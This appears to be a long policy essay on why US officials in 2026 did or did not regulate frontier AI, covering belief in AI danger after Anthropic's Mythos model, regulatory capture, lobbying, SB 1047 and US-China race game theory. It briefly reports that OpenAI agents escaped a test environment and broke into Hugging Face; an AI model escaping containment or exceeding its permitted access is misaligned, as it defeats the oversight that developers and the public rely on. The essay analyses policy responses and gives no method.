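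They therefore favor resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and repairing damage. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems. An official who agrees with them could support incident reporting and better cyber defenses but vote against licensing. Someone who expects a catastrophe would think that official was doing almost nothing.

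*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim that adoption must be slow, noting that many workers use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganize. AI that speeds up AI research would only have to spread within the company that built it, not through the whole economy. This has partly happened at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. The length of task that AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. However, AI spreads most easily in software companies, and these figures do not show that hospitals or power grids will adopt it as fast.

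The other main objection is that restrictions and monitoring may fail against a system more capable than the people overseeing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, so a leading developer failed to contain its software despite having strong reasons to do so. But OpenAI and Hugging Face then responded to the intrusion together, the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

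Members of both camps later agreed in a joint essay that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and on that question the national security practitioners are closer to the alarmed side. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, although a few did not think AGI was a useful idea for making policy.

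The Trump administration's policy on AI and hacking resembles the resilience approach. The June 2026 order gives defenders an early look at dangerous models and avoids licensing. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the venture capitalist who led Trump's AI policy until early 2026, as saying on a podcast that people were treating Mythos as "some existential threat." He did not think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their security. Sacks accepted that the model was dangerous but thought ordinary precautions would be enough.

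### Distrust of the messenger

Officials may also reject a warning because of who is giving it. In a blog post, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors, and suggested a temporary slowdown. Sacks replied in June 2026 that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons and warned that it could end humanity, only to "then race ahead anyway." Outlook Business reports that he added, "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you."

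Sacks reasons that Anthropic would act differently if it really believed in the danger, which is the same inference critics make about the government. A sincere company might keep building because it expects less careful rivals to take its place if it stops, which is the reason Anthropic gives. An insincere company would keep building for the money. If both would keep building most of the time, then doing so is only weak evidence of insincerity, as in the government's case.

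Officials need not take the warnings at face value, because warnings are easy to make and may help the company. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic did not want a pause and was using the idea to prepare for its sale of shares. He called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric." A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to act on it. Anthropic did so to some extent by keeping Mythos off the open market and later by delaying a training run, but even these steps advertised how powerful its models were.

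The companies have also hurt their own credibility. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both predicted massive job losses, then softened their predictions as they prepared to sell shares (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks said "the damage to public trust is done." An official who remembers how the job predictions were softened has some reason to discount the companies' warnings about extinction.

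Sacks was skeptical of the warnings long before this. In November 2025, he blamed the public's fear of AI on campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, according to Fortune (2025). The foundation replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February 2025 that AI companies that ask for regulation might want to crush future competitors. If officials suspect a hidden motive whenever a company or foundation warns of danger, even accurate warnings cannot persuade them.

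Officials can doubt predictions of catastrophe and still accept dangers they can check. On June 8, 2026, Sacks called AI "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" with "very little evidence to support it". In the same interview, he described Mythos as being "at the level of a cyber weapon", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports. The two statements are compatible because anyone with access to Mythos can test whether it finds flaws in software, but no test can show whether a future model will end humanity.

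Officials who distrust AI companies can only guess at the danger unless they have another source of information, so the government's own expertise is important. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, one respondent described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality," and many others complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently.

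### What changed after Mythos

The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was close to a natural experiment on officials' belief in the danger. The same officials were in office before and after it, and the new evidence was a specific ability that government experts could examine.

Before Mythos, the administration's senior officials were mostly dismissive. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects several of their statements. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." In June of that year, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, he promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear." (The column's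 author is engaged to an Anthropic employee and welcomes the administration's change of heart, but the officials made these remarks in public.)

Vance's tone changed after a White House briefing on what the new models could do. On a call in April, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, as Ramkumar and colleagues report. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned technology executives about the security of their models even earlier. They did so a week before Anthropic released Mythos, so their concern was not just a reaction to headlines.

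The White House quickly put the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials had motives besides fear. According to Platformer, they worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the additional companies and its government customers, though the company denied this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies also wanted access. A government that wants to use a model has reason to limit other people's access even if it is not very afraid of the model.

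The push for formal rules then stalled. In early May, Hassett compared the review he had in mind to the approval of new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs." Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) describes leaders across the government as "spooked" by the new models but divided over what to do and short of time before Trump's summit in China. By this account, officials had already changed their minds about the danger, and disagreement over the remedy was delaying action.

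*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft order Trump declined to sign in May would not have bound the companies either. Meanwhile, the administration continued "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for advanced models, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Officials were worried enough to intervene case by case but would not commit to a rule.

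The most forceful step was the June export-control directive. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that it in practice required Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. Using the illustrative numbers from the Bayes example, a step like this is strong evidence that officials believed in the danger. But that danger was hacking, so the directive is little evidence of whether they thought AI might escape human control or kill millions of people.

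Not every official involved had to believe in the danger for the controls to be imposed. The Commerce Department imposed them, yet Bullock notes that its head, Lutnick, had not publicly moved away from his skepticism about AI safety. In Congress, Mythos convinced at least one lawmaker. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the model's hacking abilities as her reason for backing a federal AI bill.

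Mythos is an imperfect experiment because other things changed that spring. Public anger over data centers was growing, for example, so officials may have had political reasons to sound tougher. It is also hard to know what the president believed. On April 17, Bessent and Wiles met Amodei at the White House. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he answered "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been avoiding the question, but if he meant it, the person with the most power to act was not yet paying much attention.

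A second test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. This was an actual, if limited, loss of control, whereas Mythos had only shown what an attacker might do. Yet the immediate response was weaker. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Kratsios received a briefing and a White House official said that he was monitoring the situation. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill to let the government order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. The administration's main answer was the voluntary accord in September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vance was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation.

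The government's response in July may have been weaker because officials believe in AI-assisted hackers more readily than in AI that acts on its own. Foreign hackers are a familiar enemy, while "rogue AI" still sounds like science fiction to many people. The government's legal powers may matter just as much. Export law let it restrict who used Anthropic's models, but it had no comparable way to regulate OpenAI's internal tests. The weaker response is therefore consistent with disbelief in loss of control but does not prove it.

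Officials in the Department of War seem to accept that AI may not do what people intend, but they consider falling behind a greater danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the department's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy concerns military use of AI and predates Mythos. More evidence that AI can be misaligned would not change these officials' minds unless it convinced them that misalignment is more dangerous than moving slowly.

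## Has the AI industry captured its regulators?

Officials who believe AI is dangerous might still leave the companies alone because the industry has too much influence over them. AI companies do hire lobbyists, pay for election campaigns and employ many of the people who understand the technology best. But most large industries do the same, and influence alone is not regulatory capture.

### What would count as proof

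The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971, when many economists assumed that governments regulate to protect the public from monopolies, pollution or unsafe products. Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries buy. A government can keep out competitors, fix prices and pay subsidies, and an industry can give politicians votes and money in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit.

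A few companies can outweigh a much larger public in shaping rules because each company has more at stake than each person does. Suppose a rule costs each of 250 million adults $4 a year and brings five companies $200 million each. The public loses $1 billion in total, but few people would give up a weekend to fight over $4, while each company would readily spend millions on lobbyists.

In Stigler's theory, companies want rules because rules keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the reverse case, in which an industry gets the rules weakened or removed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive" capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 book he edited with David Moss, Carpenter argued for a stricter standard of proof. Under that standard, anyone who alleges capture should say which policy would serve the public and show that the actual policy moved away from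 it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

By that standard, neither a meeting between a lobbyist and a senator nor a weak law proves capture. Better evidence would be a case where officials were ready to adopt a rule but dropped it under industry pressure, and their stated reasons for dropping it did not hold up.

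To judge whether regulators have been captured, people have to agree on what the public interest is. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. Other goals included innovation, privacy and competitiveness. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology will consider the lack of a licensing law good policy, not a sign of capture.

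### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues conducted the interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Six came up most often:

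| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding awkward facts and publicizing favorable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to executives and engineers |
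| Media capture | 7 | Shaping the news coverage that reaches officials and voters |

The interviewees gave examples of agenda-setting. Companies had published voluntary safety practices, and some experts worried that these would become the starting point for regulation. That is roughly what later happened in California and New York, whose laws mostly require developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. A former congressional staffer had suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law because it would then have little more to spend, while its competitors would have to catch up.

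Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, because by September 2026, as Karpf points out, Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This still makes sense for companies trying to reach the frontier, but not for smaller firms that adapt existing models.

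Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy. Their answers predate the fight over SB 1047, Trump's return to office and the industry's large election funds, so the interviewees might be more pessimistic now. The counts also show only how many people considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar behavior in the news. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, and the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture. These included lobbying, disregard for existing laws, hype about what AI can do, and the "revolving door", in which people move between jobs in government and industry. The team then coded 100 articles. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each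 around an international AI summit.

Two people independently read each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms across 89 articles.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because many of the mechanisms need not affect any policy. An article about a company exaggerating what its product can do counts whether or not any official believed the company. One of the most common mechanisms was disregarding or misreading existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, which is better evidence of weak enforcement than of influence over new rules.

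The results also depend on which articles one reads. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own pool but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The 40% is probably too high, because people studying capture collected those articles, and the 3% is probably too low, because reporters cannot write about private meetings they never hear of. Birhane and colleagues also made no comparison with other industries or with cases where companies lobbied and lost. They acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any of this behavior changed regulation.

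Their most useful finding concerns the arguments against regulation, at least one of which appeared in 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. In eight articles, a government had adopted the industry's position and the article also contained an appeal to competitiveness. But it is hard to tell whether lobbyists persuaded an official to worry about China or the official was already worried, so agenda-setting, the channel that experts mention most, is one of the hardest to prove.

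### Lobbying and election money

US law requires companies to report quarterly what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, up from $260,000 and $280,000 in 2023.

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and much of Meta's money went on issues such as children's safety and antitrust. The companies also don't all lobby for the same rules. Anthropic has lobbied for some that other companies oppose. The number of lobbyists may be a better guide. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also cite press reports that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

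Election spending is larger and more openly directed against regulation. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favors a single national framework over separate state laws. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for its own committees, which focus on state elections.

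Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. A group funded by Anthropic's donation supported him. The industry's spending reportedly failed in that race, but a super PAC can have an effect without winning. If legislators elsewhere conclude that sponsoring an AI bill will bring many attack ads, some of them won't sponsor one, and nobody will notice the missing bills. The effect could also be the opposite if they conclude that voters dislike candidates backed by AI money.

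There is still no binding federal law on frontier AI, which favors the larger spenders. Their spending may not be the reason, since Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no industry opposes. The spending shows that parts of the industry wanted to prevent or weaken regulation, which is one element of Carpenter's test. Showing that they succeeded requires a case where a strong rule was close to adoption.

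### California's SB 1047

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, write safety plans, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe or was about to cause one.

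Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Academics, developers of open models, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Elon Musk backed the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

Even Anthropic, which favored regulation, asked Wiener to weaken the bill by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of these changes, and the company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

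Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power and places its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. Newsom's real objection was probably to how much the vetoed bill demanded of developers, which is what the companies had complained about.

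This is fairly good evidence of corrosive capture. The industry worked for a weaker law and got it, and the governor's stated reason fits poorly with what he did next. But after the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach based on transparency, so he may have been persuaded by argument more than by pressure. California's budget also relies heavily on taxes from its technology sector, so he could have worried about companies leaving even without lobbying. Whether the public lost out depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and on whether audits would have prevented one.

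Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone his executive order, after reported calls from Sacks and others, looks similar. The timing suggests the calls influenced him, but the draft order's measures were voluntary, so the companies had less to lose than in California.

Sacks's move from venture capital to the White House raises questions about the revolving door between industry and government. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. He doubts the warnings of catastrophe, and as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, he will help oversee the report on AI risk that the White House's task force commissioned. Sacks may be sincere, but an industry can capture its regulators without bribing them or changing their minds if its allies already hold the important jobs.

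### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Sacks makes the opposite accusation, that companies such as Anthropic spread fear to get rules that hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his claim that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that damaged startups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

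The argument rests on fixed costs, which are the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose complying with a rule costs $10 million a year in audits, reports and lawyers. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, but a startup with $20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies could come to dominate a central regulatory agency without any corruption. If AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors and teachers, their professional associations might also press the agency to restrict AI for reasons that have little to do with safety.

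Amodei's November 2026 essay is a good test of the charge because he sets out five principles he wants in the law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, and outsiders would test the models and audit the companies. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A "speed limit" would restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which speeds up the work further. The last principle is to slow progress at the frontier more generally.

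The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggests giving the government the power to block training or release (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). That power would go much further than any American law on frontier AI, and it would give the government a say over training, the part of builders' control that it has affected least.

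Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He argued that the rules would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen add an objection from safety advocates, who say small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and strip out their safeguards.

Sacks is right about some of the costs. Audits and embedded evaluators are largely fixed costs, and a startup would struggle to pay for them. But a waiting period is the greatest burden for companies that rely heavily on their newest models for research, which in 2026 were the leading developers. A small business that adapts someone else's model has little to lose from it.

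The effect on startups therefore depends on who has to follow the rules. Sacks complained in October 2026 that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation shows why he might worry. Assume a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

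10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

Many startups can raise $14 million, and the cost will fall as chips improve. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much to reach. Legislators could also solve the problem by exempting companies with low revenue. California already exempts them from its heaviest duties. If Anthropic opposed such an exemption, that would be real evidence for Sacks's view of its motives.

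Amodei had answered the general charge in August. He said Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture while others see it as a check on corporate power, and that the truth depends on what the rules contain. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The company's June framework, Anthropic (2026), does place its obligations on frontier developers. It also asks for only narrow preemption of state law, and Amodei would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

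OpenAI's proposal from the same period looks more self-interested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) of the proposal finds that it describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors its safety rules would depend on. If Congress adopted it as written, the companies would quickly get relief from those laws, while the government would still have to work out how to test their models.

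Even a rule that slows the leaders might suit them. Karpf observes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slower race, and a company in front has less to fear if everyone slows down. In Stigler's terms, the leading developers would form a cartel that limits how fast their products improve instead of how many they sell. But a cartel fails if outsiders can ignore its limits. Limits that bind only the frontier companies would let smaller and foreign developers catch up, so a cartel would have little reason to seek them.

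Anthropic's voluntary conduct is ambiguous evidence of its motives. It has adopted a waiting period of its own, but of only 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed stock. A cynic could say that Anthropic chose a short wait because it cared more about its share price than about safety. But a sincere company would also avoid waiting 90 days while its rivals did not wait at all, which is why it would ask for a law.

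Some people who worry about AI more than Amodei does think his plan is too mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. This suggests another possible motive, since companies can offer moderate rules to avoid harsher ones. Birhane and colleagues note that the tobacco industry used this tactic, known as policy substitution. This motive would be more plausible for Anthropic if a pause had enough support in Congress to threaten the company.

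A rule can also have both sincere and self-interested supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" because both groups favored banning Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it was good for business. Amodei could have both motives. For the public, the important question is whether the rule would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks.

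Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without giving a regulator the power to keep startups out. It works well for ordinary accidents but is weakest against the dangers that prompted the debate, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after the worst outcomes Amodei describes there might be nobody left to sue.

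Anthropic has not got the rules it wants, whatever its motives. When several executives backed a slowdown in September, their warnings met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) calls "political intransigence in Washington". By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on how far AI could outstrip people, and Microsoft's AI chief was saying there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen count eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second essays without a new law. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials see the industry's leaders as a growing political liability. If the industry had captured its regulators in the way Stigler described, it would have got more of the regulation it asked for.

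Other parts of the industry may still have blocked the rules. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many startups and have more to fear from regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Some people have supported both sides. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November appeal for limits, yet Birhane and colleagues list him as a founder of a super PAC that promotes "industry-friendly policies". A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that the donations show what Brockman really wants, though he may instead want strict federal rules and no state ones. In either case, a public request for regulation means less when the same person pays for campaigns against people who regulate.

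### Influence from the safety side

Critics of AI regulation say that the safety movement has itself engaged in regulatory capture. According to Platformer, Sacks has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". The charge centers on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters have given a lot of money to reducing the risk of AI catastrophe. The movement's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Sacks blamed for the public's fear of AI.

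Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two months later, it reported that RAND, a research organization the foundation also funded, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. (Kevin Wei, who conducted the interviews for the capture study, was a fellow at RAND.) Critics feared the fellows and RAND would steer officials towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and towards licensing that would favor the leading companies. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work.

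A foundation is not a regulated company, so its influence is not regulatory capture in the usual sense. But Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic could have called it capture by proxy if licensing had raised the value of that investment.

The problem with this theory is that the network achieved so little. There was no licensing system, and the network's most plausible success, Biden's short-lived reporting requirement, imposed modest costs on a few of the largest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

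The industry has also paid for congressional staff. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a program that placed AI experts in Senate offices. Wei and colleagues found that such arrangements exist partly because the government has no money for the posts. A former staffer told them that more technical expertise in an office sometimes makes extreme regulation less likely. That may be because the experts share the industry's outlook, or because extreme proposals are often badly designed. If Congress paid for its own experts, it would not have to guess which explanation is right.

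### How much capture explains

Corrosive capture fits a recurring pattern in which officials start with a strong draft and end with something closer to what the companies already do. SB 1047 is the clearest example. Another possible example is the removal of outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a weaker one is the delay to Trump's order in May. The industry or its allies had the motive and the opportunity in every case, but only SB 1047 was a binding bill that they defeated when it needed just the governor's signature.

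Capture explains much less about the bigger choices. Officials had not come close to adopting a plan to nationalize AI developers or license their training runs, so lobbyists had no serious plan to defeat. Treating the lack of a fight as proof that the industry kept such plans off the agenda would make the theory impossible to disprove. Influence also did not protect Anthropic when the government restricted access to its models in June 2026, or when the Department of War fell out with the company over military use.

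Capture also cannot fully explain what has happened in other countries. Britain caps campaign spending and has nothing like American super PACs, yet it has no law on frontier AI. Private lobbying may have contributed to that, but so did ministers' hopes for investment and growth. Chinese companies have far less power over their government than American ones do, and most of them also remain privately owned. Even a captured regulator can keep strong legal powers. Critics accused the US Atomic Energy Commission of serving the nuclear industry, but nobody could run a commercial reactor without its license.

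Without the industry's money and access, SB 1047 might well have become law in California, and Trump might have signed a somewhat firmer order. Developers would then have faced audits and closer scrutiny before release, but they would still have owned their models and decided when to train the next one.

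## Do rivalry with China and economic gain outweigh the fear?

Even without lobbying, a government might leave AI developers alone. If it expects China to build powerful AI anyway, restraining its own companies could leave it weaker and still exposed to the same danger. Vice President JD Vance described this worry in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know. If Americans paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

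### The race as a two-player game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this worry justifies racing. Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their developers or let them race. The numbers here are illustrative. If only one country races, it gains a lead worth 10 points and the other loses 10. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, whoever causes it. If neither races, there is no catastrophe and both score 0.

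In a lower-danger world, the probability of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. In a higher-danger world, these probabilities are 20% and 25%. If the United States races alone in the lower-danger world, it scores 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5, while China scores −10 − 5 = −15. The table lists the American score first in each pair.

| United States | China | Lower danger (prisoner's dilemma) | Higher danger (stag hunt) |
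|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Restrains | Races | −15, 5 | −30, −10 |
| Races | Restrains | 5, −15 | −10, −30 |
| Races | Races | −10, −10 | −25, −25 |

When the danger is lower, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China shows restraint (5 rather than 0) or races (−10 rather than −15). The same is true for China, so both race and get −10, even though each would get 0 if both showed restraint.

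With higher danger, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each may be tempted to run off after a hare. Here the United States does best to restrain if China restrains, because a lead is not worth a 20% chance of catastrophe. If China races, the United States does better to race too (−25 against −30). Everything then depends on trust. If *q* is the probability that China restrains, the United States should restrain when

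−30(1 − *q*) > −10*q* − 25(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because racing pays whatever China does.

In general, the game is a stag hunt if the expected harm from racing alone is greater than the value of the lead. A more valuable lead makes cooperation harder even when the danger stays the same. If the lead in the higher-danger world were worth 18 points instead of 10, the United States would need to be about 87% sure of Chinese restraint before restraining itself.

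The example also shows how officials can accept a 25% chance of catastrophe and still race. If China is racing, the chance is already 20%, and the United States adds only 5 percentage points by joining. If it added 15, the United States would do better to stop even if China kept racing. So the decision depends less on the total danger than on how much of it a country could remove by stopping alone.

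Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if each country can check on the other and respond quickly. Suppose both agree to restraint, but the United States secretly races. It scores 5 if China doesn't notice, but −10 if China notices and races too. On average, cheating is then worse than restraint if the chance of detection is above one in three. That threshold is fairly low, but it assumes that inspectors find the cheating before it has produced a lead.

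### Which game are the two countries playing?

Most of the national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people was possible but unlikely. Officials with similar views would probably see the rivalry with China as a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who puts the danger much higher would see it as a stag hunt, in which an offer of restraint is worth making.

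The size of the lead is also in dispute. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A lead of a few months should not matter much if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it might become permanent if AI can rapidly improve itself. If AI will be extremely powerful, then both the danger and the potential benefit are greater, and it is not obvious which increases more. An official who believes everything the companies say could therefore conclude that the country must hurry.

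Verification is the weakest point. Disagreement over inspection helped defeat the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, and software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. But training a frontier model requires large data centers, which can be inspected. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Congress could require such audits in the United States, but audits in China would need Beijing's agreement.

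Lifland wants the United States to seek such an agreement, because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown that safety would require. His proposed pause would show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The plan makes sense if the race is a stag hunt, in which evidence of American restraint could persuade China to hold back too, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would use the pause to catch up.

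### Race talk and chip sales

American officials have openly given rivalry as a reason to hold back on regulation. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and in it the president set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration also proposed research on controlling AI systems and testing them for national security risks, but it argued that keeping the lead required freeing private companies from "bureaucratic red tape". That argument assumes that companies left alone will move faster than the state, and the race argument needs this assumption to explain private ownership.

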